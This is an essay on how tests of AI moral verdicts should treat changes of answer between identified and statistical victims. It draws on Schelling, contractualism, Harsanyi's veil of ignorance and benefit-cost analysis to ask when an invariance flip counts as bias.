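# Identified victims and statistical lives in tests of AI moral verdicts: bias or fairness

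## Identified people, statistical people and tests that swap them

In 1968 the American economist Thomas Schelling published "The Life You Save May Be Your Own", an essay on what it is worth to prevent deaths. In it he drew a contrast that became famous. If a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, strangers will swamp the post office with small coins to save her. But if a report comes out that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and cause a "barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths", few people will shed a tear or write a check. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, quotes the passage in full and observes that researchers still use such stories in experiments and theory.

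The girl is an identified person, someone known before the decision to be the one who will be harmed or helped. The hospital patients are statistical people, members of a group in which some will be harmed but nobody can say in advance which. People are more inclined to help the girl, a tendency that psychologists call the identified victim effect and usually regard as a bias. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) examines this tendency in health, the environment and the law. Some moral philosophers think that part of it is fair, because a person who will almost certainly die without help has a stronger claim to help than anyone whose risk is small. The girl differs from the Massachusetts patients in her risk of dying as well as in being identified.

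Schelling wanted to value safety programs without putting a price on any particular person's life, so he asked what a small reduction in the risk of death is worth to the people who run the risk. Banzhaf (2013), in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)*, traces the problem back to a dispute at the RAND Corporation, a military think tank, over a bombing study that had given no weight to the lives of aircrews. He illustrates Schelling's answer with air pollution. Suppose cleaner air lowers the risk of early death by 1 in 500,000 for each of a city's million residents, so the city can expect two fewer deaths. Every resident benefits slightly if the change is judged ex ante, that is, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Judged ex post, by how people actually fare, about two residents gain years of life and the rest gain nothing.

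The old dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) points out that millions of people take moral advice from language models, the systems behind chatbots, and that doctors consult them on diagnoses. An invariance test, one common way to examine such a system, changes a feature assumed to be irrelevant and checks whether the verdict stays the same. A model that paid for the girl and turned down the hospitals could fail such a test. Whether it had made a mistake would depend on whether the tester had changed only the description of the people in danger or also how much risk each person bears.

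### Testing verdicts when there is no answer key

Testers have no agreed list of right answers for choices between operations and hospital taxes, as they do for arithmetic. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested models on everyday quarrels from a Reddit forum, and they write that "correctness" is undefined in normative judgment. Researchers can compare a model with human respondents, but that is slow and expensive, and online respondents increasingly let an AI answer for them. Kilov and colleagues cite a study in which such answers made up as much as 45% of submissions. Kilov and colleagues also reject having one model grade another, because the tester would first need to know that the grader has the moral competence being tested.

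Consistency tests partly get around this. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) developed them for a different purpose, checking systems that have become better than the people checking them. Each test uses a relation P between several questions and a relation Q that must hold between the true answers whenever P holds. If a model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

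The method exposed errors even in very strong systems. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far above human level, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored a position in ways that make no difference to the game. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, to decide on bail for 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail, then granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

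All of this assumes that a true answer exists, even if nobody knows it. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, so Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) could compare consistency with accuracy in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, though the correlation ranged from above 0.9 on some checks to too weak to be useful on others. They also built a forecaster that corrected its own inconsistencies on the checks they chose, but its forecasts became no more accurate. Nobody can run the same comparison for moral verdicts, because no future event will settle the case of the girl and the hospitals.

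The method also needs a rule that is true. The rule is clearly true for a rotated chessboard without pawns. For moral cases, the rule itself is usually in dispute, and violating a false rule proves nothing. Passing the test proves little in either domain, because a system that ignored every detail and always answered "fund the operation" would be consistent.

### The invariance condition and the flip rate

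Most tests of moral verdicts use the simplest rule of this type: change something irrelevant, and the answer should not change. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, give it a formal statement as part of ICE-Guard, a framework for finding bias in the decisions of language models. Let x be a written case and f(x) the model's decision on it. The tester sorts the features of the case into a set S, which ought to bear on the decision, and a set Z, which ought not. An operation O_z rewrites features in Z and leaves S alone. A model that does not rely on irrelevant features then satisfies

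f(x) = f(O_z(x))

for every permitted operation O_z. When the two sides differ, the model has flipped. The flip rate is the share of item pairs in which this happens. With N cases, and with d_i equal to 1 if f(x_i) ≠ f(O_z(x_i)) and 0 otherwise, it is

FR = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_N) / N.

Basu and Chakraborty built 3,000 short cases in ten fields, including hiring, sentencing, lending and health care, and tested eleven models on samples of them. In some pairs of cases, "James Smith" became "Jamal Washington", while in others a Harvard study became a community college study, or a 95% survival rate became a 5% death rate. The average flip rates were 2.2% for changes to names and other demographic details, 5.8% for changes to credentials and 5.0% for changes to wording.

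These figures are hard to interpret without an estimate of noise. Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, and trivial rewording can change a close verdict. Basu and Chakraborty therefore made 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or in a single synonym, such as "substantial" for "significant", and found that about 5% of verdicts flipped. They count a flip rate as evidence of bias only if it is significantly higher than this baseline. In a set of 100 pairs, their exact binomial test would need ten flips to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 2.2% for names is well below the 5% baseline.

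The single 5% baseline is rough, though. Three of the eleven models flipped in only 1.1% to 1.3% of all pairs, so their noise level can hardly be 5%. van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the same dilemmas three times on four other models, and the verdicts varied between runs in 4% to 13% of cases. Given that range, the 7.5% of verdicts flipped by small surface edits looks mostly like noise, but the 24.3% flipped by retelling the story from another point of view is too high for that. To interpret a flip rate, a tester should measure the noise on the same model with the same type of case.

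### Who decides what is irrelevant

The tester decides which features go in S and which go in Z, and the formula includes no check on that choice. The same flip therefore counts as bias or as good judgment depending on where the tester put the feature.

This is rarely a problem for a job applicant's name, but credentials are harder. In one of the ICE-Guard cases, a company's revenue, margins and growth stay fixed, while a "strong buy" rating comes either from JP Morgan's top analyst or from a retail investor's blog. Basu and Chakraborty list the source of the rating as irrelevant, so they count a model as showing "authority bias" if it recommends buying in one version and holding in the other. But an analyst with a good record may know something that isn't in the published figures, and an investor who gives that rating more weight has not obviously erred. The choice matters a good deal to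 their results, because changes of credential in finance produced the study's highest flip rate, 22.6%. If the source of a rating were moved from Z to S, those flips would no longer count as violations.

Kilov and colleagues say their method extends only to fields where relevant and irrelevant features "can be separated by design", and that the added material must leave the morally relevant structure of a case unchanged. They added emotional anecdotes, stray details and unrelated chat histories to moral vignettes, and had two experts check a sample of the added details. Eight models still named much the same moral considerations. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise had two reviewers read 100 rewritten dilemmas, and both judged that every one preserved the core conflict. Checks like these catch careless editing, but they cannot settle a question on which thoughtful reviewers would disagree. If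 the reviewers share the tester's moral theory, the checks will not even reveal that the question is open to dispute.

Schelling's pair is a hard case for this reason. A tester might put "whether the victim is identified" into Z, next to hair color. But switching from the girl to the hospitals changes the name and hair, the number of people in danger, the size of each person's risk and when the deaths will occur. Any of these changes could make the verdict flip on that pair.

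### Four levels of identifiability

Even the phrase "not identified" covers several situations, which Żuradzki distinguishes with a story about five women in danger. If you do nothing, Alice will die, and so will one of Barbara, Cecilia, Dorothea and Eva. You can save Alice or the other woman who would die, but not both.

- **Identified beforehand.** This is Alice's position. You know before you act that she is the one who will die or be saved.
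- **Identifiable afterwards.** If you save Alice, one of the other four dies. You could not have named her in advance, but you can find out who she was.
- **Unidentifiable for technical reasons.** If you save the other woman, all four survive, and you never learn which of them would have died. There is still a fact about it. It was one particular woman, with her own DNA, and only the limits of your knowledge or equipment hide her from you.
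- **Statistical in the strict sense.** Suppose instead that the process which threatened the four was indeterminate. All four survive, and no fact settles which of them you saved. There would have been an answer only if you had chosen differently and let the process run.

Żuradzki thinks it reasonable to apply the last of these to the vaccination of a large population, where there may be no truth about who would have died without the vaccine. The ordinary label "statistical people" covers everyone who is not identified beforehand. In 2018 he knew of no psychological experiment that distinguished between the levels. This matters when reading reports about "statistical victims", because philosophers who defend some priority for identified people do not all draw the line at the same level.

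People can also move between levels without any change in their bodies or the risk they face. For example, a vaccine might fail in carriers of a rare gene. A genetic test before the vaccination campaign would make identified people of the carriers, who would otherwise become identifiable only afterwards.

*Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007) treats the distinction as a matter of degree. In this account, identification is information about who bears how much risk. The paper describes a two-stage lottery in which each person first draws a high or low level of risk, and chance then decides who dies. The lives are statistical before anyone knows the draws, when everyone faces the same risk, and they become identified once the draws are known and differ widely.

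Such information can reverse a decision based on a purely financial rule. The economist and philosopher John Broome noticed that a project expected to kill one unknown worker may pass a cost-benefit test, but the same project fails if the planners know which worker will die, because no sum would compensate him. Hammitt and Treich show that the decision can reverse even when no death is certain. For example, their formulas can be applied to two people who each own 100 units of wealth, which are worth nothing to them if they die, and who will both survive the year without the project. The project adds an average risk of death of 0.1. If neither knows who bears the risk, each would want about 11.1 units to accept it. If both know that one of them bears a risk of 0.2 and the other none, the endangered person wants 25 and the safe one nothing, an average of 12.5. A project that brings in 12 units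 per person therefore passes if neither knows who is at risk but fails if both know, although the expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both cases.

An official who averaged the two people's expected utilities, instead of adding up the compensation they demand, would approve the project with or without the information, because the average is 100.8 with the project and 100 without it. So two standard methods of public accounting differ on whether the information should matter, and neither involves sympathy for an identified person.

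### One choice and five swaps

These changes are easier to separate if everything else stays the same. Suppose an official can spend a fixed sum of money in one of two ways. The money can pay for a treatment that will save Maria, who will certainly die without it, or it can spare Peter, also known by name, the permanent loss of the use of a leg. An AI system must say which option the official should fund.

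The case includes Peter because his option never changes. If the tester set Maria against an unnamed patient in the same danger, a judge with no preference between them would still have to pick one, and the pick would show very little. With Peter on the other side, a flip means that rewriting the life-saving option changed whether the judge chose it over saving Peter's leg.

Each of five swaps rewrites the life-saving option in its own way.

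| Swap | Life-saving option, one version | Life-saving option, other version |
|---|---|---|
| Name-only swap | Maria, shown in a photograph, will die without treatment | Patient 4417 will die without treatment |
| Group swap | Maria will die without treatment | Maria, Jonas, Aisha, Tom and Li will each die without treatment, and the same sum treats all five |
| Selection swap | Ten patients will die without a drug and the sum buys one course; the hospital has already drawn the recipient, whose name the official does not know | The same ten patients and the same drug; the hospital will draw the recipient tomorrow |
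| Risk-spread swap | Maria will die without treatment | Each of 1,000 people runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, and the sum removes the risk |
| Treatment-prevention swap | Maria is ill now and will die without treatment | The sum prevents future cases of the same illness among people now healthy, with one death fewer expected |

The name-only swap is the narrowest, but a tester can still spoil it by adding other details. Patient 4417 is as much an identified person as Maria, since the number refers to one particular person with the same prognosis. But if the story about Maria mentions two small children, it adds people who would suffer if she died, and the two cases no longer differ only in how the patient is described. Adding an age or occupation can cause the same problem.

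In the group swap the number of lives at stake goes up from one to five, which happens in none of the other pairs.

In both versions of the selection swap, the official does not know which of the ten patients would receive the drug. If the official funds it, each patient has a one in ten chance of receiving it before the draw, while after the draw one patient is certain to receive it and the other nine are certain not to.

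The risk-spread swap gives each of 1,000 people a 1/1,000 risk of death, which keeps the expected number of deaths at one but allows the actual number to vary. If the risks are independent, there is about a 37% chance that nobody would have died anyway and about a 26% chance that two or more would have. The tester could instead stipulate that exactly one of a thousand vials is contaminated, so exactly one person will die. Żuradzki faces the same choice in his vaccination examples and assumes that it makes no moral difference. Others may disagree, so the tester ought to specify which version is meant.

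The treatment-prevention swap is the least controlled because it changes several things at once. It moves the deaths into the future, replaces a sick person with healthy ones, and usually spreads the risk, since nobody knows which of the healthy people would have fallen ill. If the verdict flips, this pair alone can't show which of those changes caused it.

How a tester should score a flip on each swap depends partly on how one compares what the people involved could lose. Philosophers call a person's reason to be helped, or to object to a policy, a claim, and its strength depends on how much that person could lose. Maria could lose her life and Peter the use of a leg, so her claim is stronger. When the risk is spread over a thousand people, the comparison depends on whether one makes it before the outcome is known (ex ante) or after (ex post). Ex ante, each of the thousand has a claim to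 be rid of a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, while Peter is certain to lose the use of a leg. Under ex ante contractualism, which holds that an act must be justifiable to each person given that person's prospects, one compares these claims one person at a time. Ex post, whoever would have died has a claim as strong as Maria's. Aggregation, which means adding up many people's smaller claims to outweigh one person's larger claim, is another way to favor the thousand, even if each of their claims is weaker than Peter's.

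## The case for treating a changed verdict as an error

Suppose the official treats Maria rather than saving Peter's leg, but saves the leg when the risk of death is spread over a thousand people. Many philosophers and economists would say that the official has made a mistake somewhere. They have at least four arguments for this, and a tester who relies on one should know which, because the arguments lead to different conclusions in slightly different cases.

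### Every life saved has the same worth

Żuradzki quotes Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, who wrote of HIV spending that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". If an official should also save as many lives as the money allows, it makes no difference whether anyone knows whose lives they are. Act consequentialists, who judge an act solely by its actual or expected results, must agree. James (2013), in *When Helping the Victim Matters More Than Helping a Victim*, reports that consequentialists see no rational basis for treating the two kinds of victim differently, but argues against them.

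Żuradzki supports the view by asking what it takes to identify someone. A person's surname, ID number or genotype is irrelevant to whether an official should help them. If identification instead requires some contact with the person, it is hard to say why seeing a face should count for more than seeing a finger. This argument is persuasive about name-only swaps, but it has less force against someone who favors Maria because she is certain to die, since the size of her risk is not just a way of identifying her.

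In a risk-spread swap, the argument requires the same verdict, but it needs another premise if the thousand risks are independent. The number of deaths is then uncertain, and the equal worth of lives doesn't determine how an official should value the gamble. The usual premise is that the official should go by the expected number of lives.

Most people who would give Maria priority accept that her life is worth no more than anyone else's. They deny the other premise, that the reason to help depends only on how many lives the help will save. The argument includes no defense of that premise.

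### Deciding as you would with full information

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) reach a similar conclusion without adding up lives. In their main example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them, and she can make only one medicine for both. The safe medicine leaves each child with considerably impaired sight (a utility of 0.8, where full sight is 1). The risky medicine gives one child full sight and leaves the other severely impaired (0.65), and each child is equally likely to get the better result. Each child's expected utility is 0.825 with the risky medicine, so a guardian who knew only the odds would choose it.

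Teresa gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. If she knew that Bill would lose, or that Adam would, she would choose the safe medicine, even though the risky one has the higher total (1.65 against 1.6). She doesn't know which child would lose, but she knows that one of them would and that she would choose the safe medicine in either case. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that choosing it now is a basic requirement of rationality. Their principle of full information requires that if you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way before you know which state is actual.

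One could object that both guardians would have agreed to the gamble. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardians would have agreed because they didn't know who would lose. If Teresa knew that Bill would lose, she could hardly justify the risky medicine to him by saying that his guardian, who didn't know, had thought it a good bet.

The principle applies straightforwardly to the official if exactly one of a thousand vials is contaminated. There are a thousand possible states, and in each one a fully informed official would see a particular person who, like Maria, is certain to die. An official who puts Maria's life before Peter's leg would put that person's life first in every state, and so must also put the life first now, without knowing whose it is.

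This reasoning no longer works if the risks are independent. Perhaps none of the thousand would have died, and an official who knew that would save Peter's leg. The ranking is then not the same in every state, so the principle doesn't apply. Enlarging the group to a million people makes the chance of no deaths extremely small, but not zero. A defender could relax the condition to "nearly every state", but would then need a further rule for how much the rare exceptions count.

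Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve themselves set two other limits on the principle. It gives no guidance when only one person's interests are at stake, because if Teresa were treating Adam alone, she would want the risky medicine in one state and the safe one in the other. It also does not settle whether a chance has value of its own. Suppose Teresa must choose between the risky medicine and one that is certain to favor Adam. She should be indifferent if only the children's eventual sight matters, but she should prefer the risky medicine if giving Bill an even chance is fairer to him. An official who values chances in this way might also see a difference between Maria, who never had a chance, and the unlucky one among the thousand, who had a very good one.

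Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's real-world case is breast cancer screening. In 2009 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged the expected harms to each woman slightly greater than the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that doctors should not urge a patient to do something with more expected harm than benefit for her. But they think public officials have a further duty to the women who would otherwise die early. Officials could, for instance, take money from services that bring every woman a modest benefit and spend it on reducing false alarms, so that screening becomes worth having. Each woman's prospects might be slightly worse as a result, but fewer women would die young.

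### Harsanyi's veil of ignorance

The economist John Harsanyi proposed that an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone affected, and choose whatever gives the highest expected utility. This means maximizing the average of everyone's expected utility. A public official is supposed to reason this way, behind a "veil of ignorance", even when the names are known.

Reasoning from behind a veil of ignorance requires the same verdict when a danger to one person is replaced by a risk spread over many, whether or not the individual risks are independent. Suppose there are 1,001 people: Peter and a thousand others, including Maria. If only Maria is in danger and she will die without help, someone behind the veil has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being her. If the risk is spread, each of the thousand has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying without help. The chance of being one of them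 is 1,000 in 1,001, so the overall chance of dying is again 1 in 1,001. The chance of being Peter doesn't change either.

For Adam and Bill, though, the veil favors the risky medicine even if everyone knows that Bill will be the loser, because 0.825 is better than 0.8. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve choose the safe medicine whether or not the loser is known (leaving aside any value in the chance itself). The loser's identity is therefore irrelevant under both methods, but they lead to different choices. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve object that the veil ignores the separateness of persons, because it treats Bill's loss as a bad outcome in one life that might have gone better, when the gain actually goes to Adam.

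### Identified lives in benefit-cost analysis

In Hammitt and Treich's example, the benefit-cost verdict depended on whether anyone knew who was at risk, but the average they take from Harsanyi stayed the same. Such changes in the verdict do not always favor identified people.

Their formulas can also produce the opposite result. Suppose two people again own 100 units of wealth each, but each has only an even chance of surviving the year. A program will raise their chances of survival by 0.2 on average. If neither knows who will benefit, each would pay up to 28.6 units for it. If both know which of them will gain 0.4 and which will gain nothing, the first would pay up to 44.4 and the second nothing, an average of 22.2. A program that costs 25 units per person therefore passes while the beneficiary is unknown and fails once the beneficiary is identified. This happens because people who are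 more likely to survive have more use for their money, so the amount they will pay rises more slowly than the benefit.

The result also depends on what analysts ask. If they ask how much compensation the two would want for giving up the program, the average is 40 units with or without the information. Identifying the people who will gain can also raise the total if they were already in greater danger than others. Suppose two people in a group of 1,000 will die without a project that would save one of them. If everyone shared the risk, the group would together pay about 100 units for the project, while the two people would pay 200 if they knew who they were.

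Hammitt and Treich also consider altruism. People who care about their neighbors' overall well-being will count a project's costs to those neighbors as well as its safety benefits, so their concern can't turn a bad project into a good one. Hammitt and Treich instead suggest political explanations for the public's preference. For example, a mining company's director who refuses to pay to rescue a trapped man may be prosecuted, however much the company has spent on preventing accidents.

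Cost-effectiveness analysis counts expected lives or years of life without putting a price on them, and its results don't depend on who is identified. A tester who wants an official method to support the invariance condition can therefore cite it, but not benefit-cost analysis. Cost-effectiveness analysis has also drawn complaints. When Oregon used it to rank medical treatments, caps for exposed teeth ranked above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill.

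### Answering to the person who will be harmed

Contractualism is the view that an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. One version of it also gives no weight to whether victims are identified. Its support for these methods may seem surprising, because contractualism forbids aggregation. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, attributes this version, called ex post contractualism, to T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Scanlon compares how heavy the burdens of a principle are for the people they fall on, leaving aside how likely anyone was to be one of those people, and the strongest single claim wins.

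The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz defended the ex post view with this example. A hundred laborers are about to till a field that contains one mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can remove the mine, but doing so will give you pneumonia. The explosion would harm the laborer ten times as much as pneumonia would harm you. If each laborer's claim is discounted to match his 1% risk, it is a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz thinks this is plainly wrong, because you know that the mine will injure someone, and not knowing who is no reason to reduce his claim by 99%.

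Scanlon had another reason for rejecting the ex ante view. A rule that drafts a few people at random for painful medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects, because the research would help so many. Nobody could object to such a rule based on their prospects, but its victims obviously could based on how they fare. Scanlon later changed his mind, endorsing an ex ante view in 2013.

On the ex post view, the official must treat the thousand like Maria if one of them is sure to die. If their risks are independent, it is possible that no one will die. Scanlon's 1998 wording allows no discount for this, but Otsuka, in *Risking Life and Limb*, proposes discounting a complaint by the chance that someone suffers the harm, rather than the chance that a particular person does. With a thousand independent risks of 1 in 1,000, the chance that someone dies is about 63%. The claim then keeps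 63% of its full weight, which most people would still rank above a leg, whereas an ex ante discount would leave it with 0.1%.

The disagreement over aggregation becomes clear if the money could save ten thousand people, and not just Peter, from losing a leg. Someone choosing behind Harsanyi's veil would accept that some number of lost legs outweighs Maria's life, whereas ex post contractualism holds that no number does.

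| Argument | Same verdict if exactly one of the thousand will die? | Same verdict if the risks are independent? | Can enough lost legs outweigh one life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal worth of lives | Yes | Yes, if expected lives are what counts | Unsettled without a common scale for lives and legs |
| Full information | Yes, if chances have no value of their own | No ruling | Depends on how much priority the worse off have |
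| Harsanyi's veil | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ex post contractualism | Yes | Yes for Scanlon in 1998; for Otsuka, if 63% of a claim to life still outweighs a leg | No |

### Bridges, aircraft and two attempts at repair

Elizabeth Ashford and others have objected that ex post contractualism would forbid much of ordinary life. Anyone who builds enough bridges can predict that some worker will fall to his death. That worker's claim is stronger than the claim of any driver who saves half an hour, and the theory does not let the drivers combine their claims. It would forbid aviation for the same reason, since aircraft sometimes fall on people who never chose to fly. Scanlon answered that builders need only take reasonable precautions. But precautions work by making accidents less likely, and his theory had ruled out considering likelihood.

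The difficulty arises for anyone, contractualist or not, who wants the same verdict on Broome's project whether or not the planners know which worker will die. They must either reject the project in both cases or approve it even when the planners know the worker's name. Ex post contractualists have reason to reject it and followers of Harsanyi have reason to approve it, but both options are hard to accept.

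Suikkanen tries to rescue the ex post view by adding a second ground for complaint. If Jones plays Russian roulette with Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still object to having been put at risk. If it does fire, Smith can object both to the risk and to being killed. Each person may therefore add up the harm they suffered and the risks they lived under, but nobody may combine different people's complaints. Banning bridges or aircraft would also expose people to serious risks, because bridges and aircraft save lives. Suikkanen argues that once those risks count, nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allows bridges and aircraft.

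This makes the theory less demanding, but it also weakens the case for invariance. Maria is certain to die without treatment, while the unlucky one among the thousand faced only a tiny risk. Both die, but Maria has the stronger combined complaint. If risk counts for enough, saving Peter from the certain loss of a leg could take priority over protecting the thousand but not over saving Maria, and both of the official's verdicts would be right.

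Suikkanen openly favors an identified person in one case, taken from Johann Frick. A miner called Gareth is trapped, and the money for his rescue could instead fund safety measures that lower the risk of death for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Suikkanen would rescue Gareth, partly because people assure one another that they will help in an emergency, and Gareth could complain that this assurance had proved worthless. If the safety measures covered a million other miners, they would save 20,000 lives on average, and Suikkanen would choose them over the rescue. The theory doesn't predict these answers, attractive as they are, because, as Suikkanen himself says, one can set the weight of risk to match almost any plausible view about when the larger group should take priority.

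Zameska (2025) challenges invariance more directly in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. The principle in the title requires us to treat two cases alike if the expected loss is the same and only its distribution across possible outcomes differs. Zameska argues that ex post contractualists must reject it. Suppose you must either fire once at a person in front of you, using a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is 1/6 in each case.

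Contractualism requires you to justify your actions to actual people. If someone is in the box, you could justify either choice, because the two complaints are equally strong. If the box is empty and you fire the gun, you have put a real person at risk for the sake of nobody. Destroying the box is the only choice you can be sure of justifying, so Zameska concludes that you should destroy it.

One can turn this reasoning around. If the chamber is empty and the box is full, destroying the box kills someone to protect a person who was in no danger. Zameska would answer that the person in front of the gun at least exists and is owed a justification. Whether that answer is enough depends on whether contractualists should worry more about acting for nobody's sake or about killing someone to protect a person who was already safe.

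The argument supports only a limited priority for identified people, since it applies only where we don't know whether there is anyone on the other side. If one of a thousand vials is contaminated, there is certainly someone, so Maria gets no advantage. Independent risks are harder to classify. All thousand people exist, like the person facing the revolver, but it may be that none of them would have died. Zameska describes statistical lives in terms of that possibility, which would favor Maria, but the comparison with the revolver suggests that what matters is that the people exist.

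Zameska also suggests discounting a complaint by the chance that there is anyone to make it. This would keep remote possibilities from dominating every decision, but it would make little difference in aviation, where we can be almost sure there will be victims. Because Zameska keeps the ban on aggregation, the view seems to imply that you should destroy the box even if it might contain a hundred people. Zameska acknowledges that readers may take this as an argument against contractualism itself.

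### Which of the two verdicts is wrong

As with the World Cup forecasts, a flip doesn't show which of the two answers to correct. Suppose a model chooses the safe medicine when told that Bill would lose from the risky one, but chooses the risky medicine when the loser is unknown. Either way, this counts as one flip, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would say the second answer was wrong, while Harsanyi would say the first was, because protecting Bill leaves Adam too much worse off.

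The mistake is easier to identify in the case of the official with whom this section began. If a life matters more than the use of a leg, the mistake was to do too little for the thousand. But if the money could have spared ten thousand people the loss of a leg, a follower of Harsanyi might conclude that the mistake was to fund Maria's treatment. The same uncertainty appears in complaints about public spending. Hammitt and Treich trace the phrase "statistical murder", which condemns the neglect of unidentified people, to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. They also note that spending large sums on a few people may be wasteful, and unfair to others who get no attention.

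Making the verdicts agree does not necessarily improve them. In the field experiments on charitable giving reported in *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught people that donors give more to identified victims than to statistical ones. People then gave less to the identified victims and no more to the statistical ones, so the total fell. If the original error was giving too little to statistical victims, the lesson made donors more consistent without correcting that error.

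## Ex ante contractualism: comparing claims before the outcome is known

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) develops a version of contractualism under which an official can be right both to treat Maria and to save Peter's leg when a thousand people share the danger. Like ex post contractualism, this version forbids adding up different people's claims, but it measures those claims ex ante, before the outcome is known.

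To apply the theory, the official works out how well each person can expect to fare under each option, multiplying the value of every possible outcome for that person by its probability. With two options, A and B, person i's complaint against A is what i can expect to lose if the official chooses it:

c_i(A) = EU_i(B) − EU_i(A)

Here EU_i is i's expected utility, and anyone who can expect to do at least as well under A as under the other option has no complaint against A. A complaint against a 1-in-1,000 risk of death is therefore a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. The official finds the strongest single complaint against each option, regardless of how many people share it, and chooses the option whose strongest complaint is weaker.

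### Three vaccines for a million children

Frick's main example is Mass Vaccination, which *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) sets out with numbers. A virus will kill a million children unless officials give them one of three vaccines.

- **The leg vaccine** saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyzes one of each child's legs.
- **The risky vaccine** gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed. In the other 0.1% of cases it does nothing and the child dies. Each child's result is independent of the others'.
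- **The genotype vaccine** leaves 999,000 children unharmed and does nothing for 1,000 children with a particular genotype. Officials know who these children are, and all of them will die.

The risky vaccine will also leave about 1,000 children dead. Żuradzki puts the chance of between 900 and 1,100 deaths at about 99%. Frick calls the children who die after the risky vaccine "luckless" and those who die after the genotype vaccine "doomed".

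Rüger assigns a utility of 10 to life in full health, 8 to life with a paralyzed leg and 0 to death. A child's expected utility under the risky vaccine is 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. These figures determine the strongest complaints in each pairwise choice.

| Choice | Strongest complaints | Vaccine to use |
|---|---|---|
| Leg or risky vaccine | 1.99 against the leg vaccine, from every child; none against the risky vaccine | Risky |
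| Leg or genotype vaccine | 2 against the leg vaccine, from each of 999,000 children; 8 against the genotype vaccine, from each of the 1,000 doomed | Leg |
| Risky or genotype vaccine | 0.01 against the risky vaccine, from each of 999,000 children; 9.99 against the genotype vaccine, from each of the 1,000 doomed | Risky |

The doomed children's complaint in the middle row is 8 rather than 10 because the leg vaccine would have left them with a paralyzed leg. Rüger thinks Frick overlooks this, but the difference doesn't change the verdict.

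The risky and genotype vaccines produce the same average, 9.99, so a follower of Harsanyi would be indifferent between them and prefer either to the leg vaccine. An ex post contractualist would choose the leg vaccine over both. Frick's theory distinguishes between the risky and genotype vaccines, although about 1,000 people would die with either. With the risky vaccine, officials know that someone will die, whereas with the genotype vaccine, in Frick's words, "there is someone whom we know will die".

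### One child at a time

Frick's argument for the risky vaccine begins with a single patient. Suppose that only Ann has the virus and that you care only about what is good for her. The leg vaccine is worth 8 to her and the risky vaccine 9.99, so you choose the risky one. Adding a second child in the same position, with a separate dose and an independent risk, doesn't change Ann's prospects, and the two children's interests don't conflict. The same holds for each further child, up to the millionth. Whatever happens, you can tell each family that you did what was best for their child on the information you had.

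This reasoning relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires us to choose an option if it gives every person higher expected utility than any alternative. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject the principle, but in their example of Adam and Bill, one child gains at the other's expense, whereas in Mass Vaccination no child survives because another child dies.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) gives a case that shows what can go wrong without the principle. A pollutant in the groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger. A chemical would neutralize it, but would give each of the state's forty million residents an independent 1-in-40-million risk of death. The chance that at least one of them dies is about 63%, so an ex post contractualist who discounts the complaint against death only by that chance would forbid the chemical. In Santa Barbara County,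 with about 450,000 residents, the chance of a death is only about 1%, which might be low enough to permit it. If every local authority served a population of that size and decided for itself, all of them could release the chemical. The same people would then face the same risks that the state was forbidden to impose, and Steuwer asks which of them the state would have wronged by imposing those risks.

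### What is owed to someone who loses the gamble

After a risk has led to harm, telling a family that it was worth taking may not be enough. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, makes this point with the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an airliner. In his example, ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million lifetime risk of such an injury. Each person's complaint is tiny compared with that of a passenger who would have to give up flying, so Frick's theory permits the flights.

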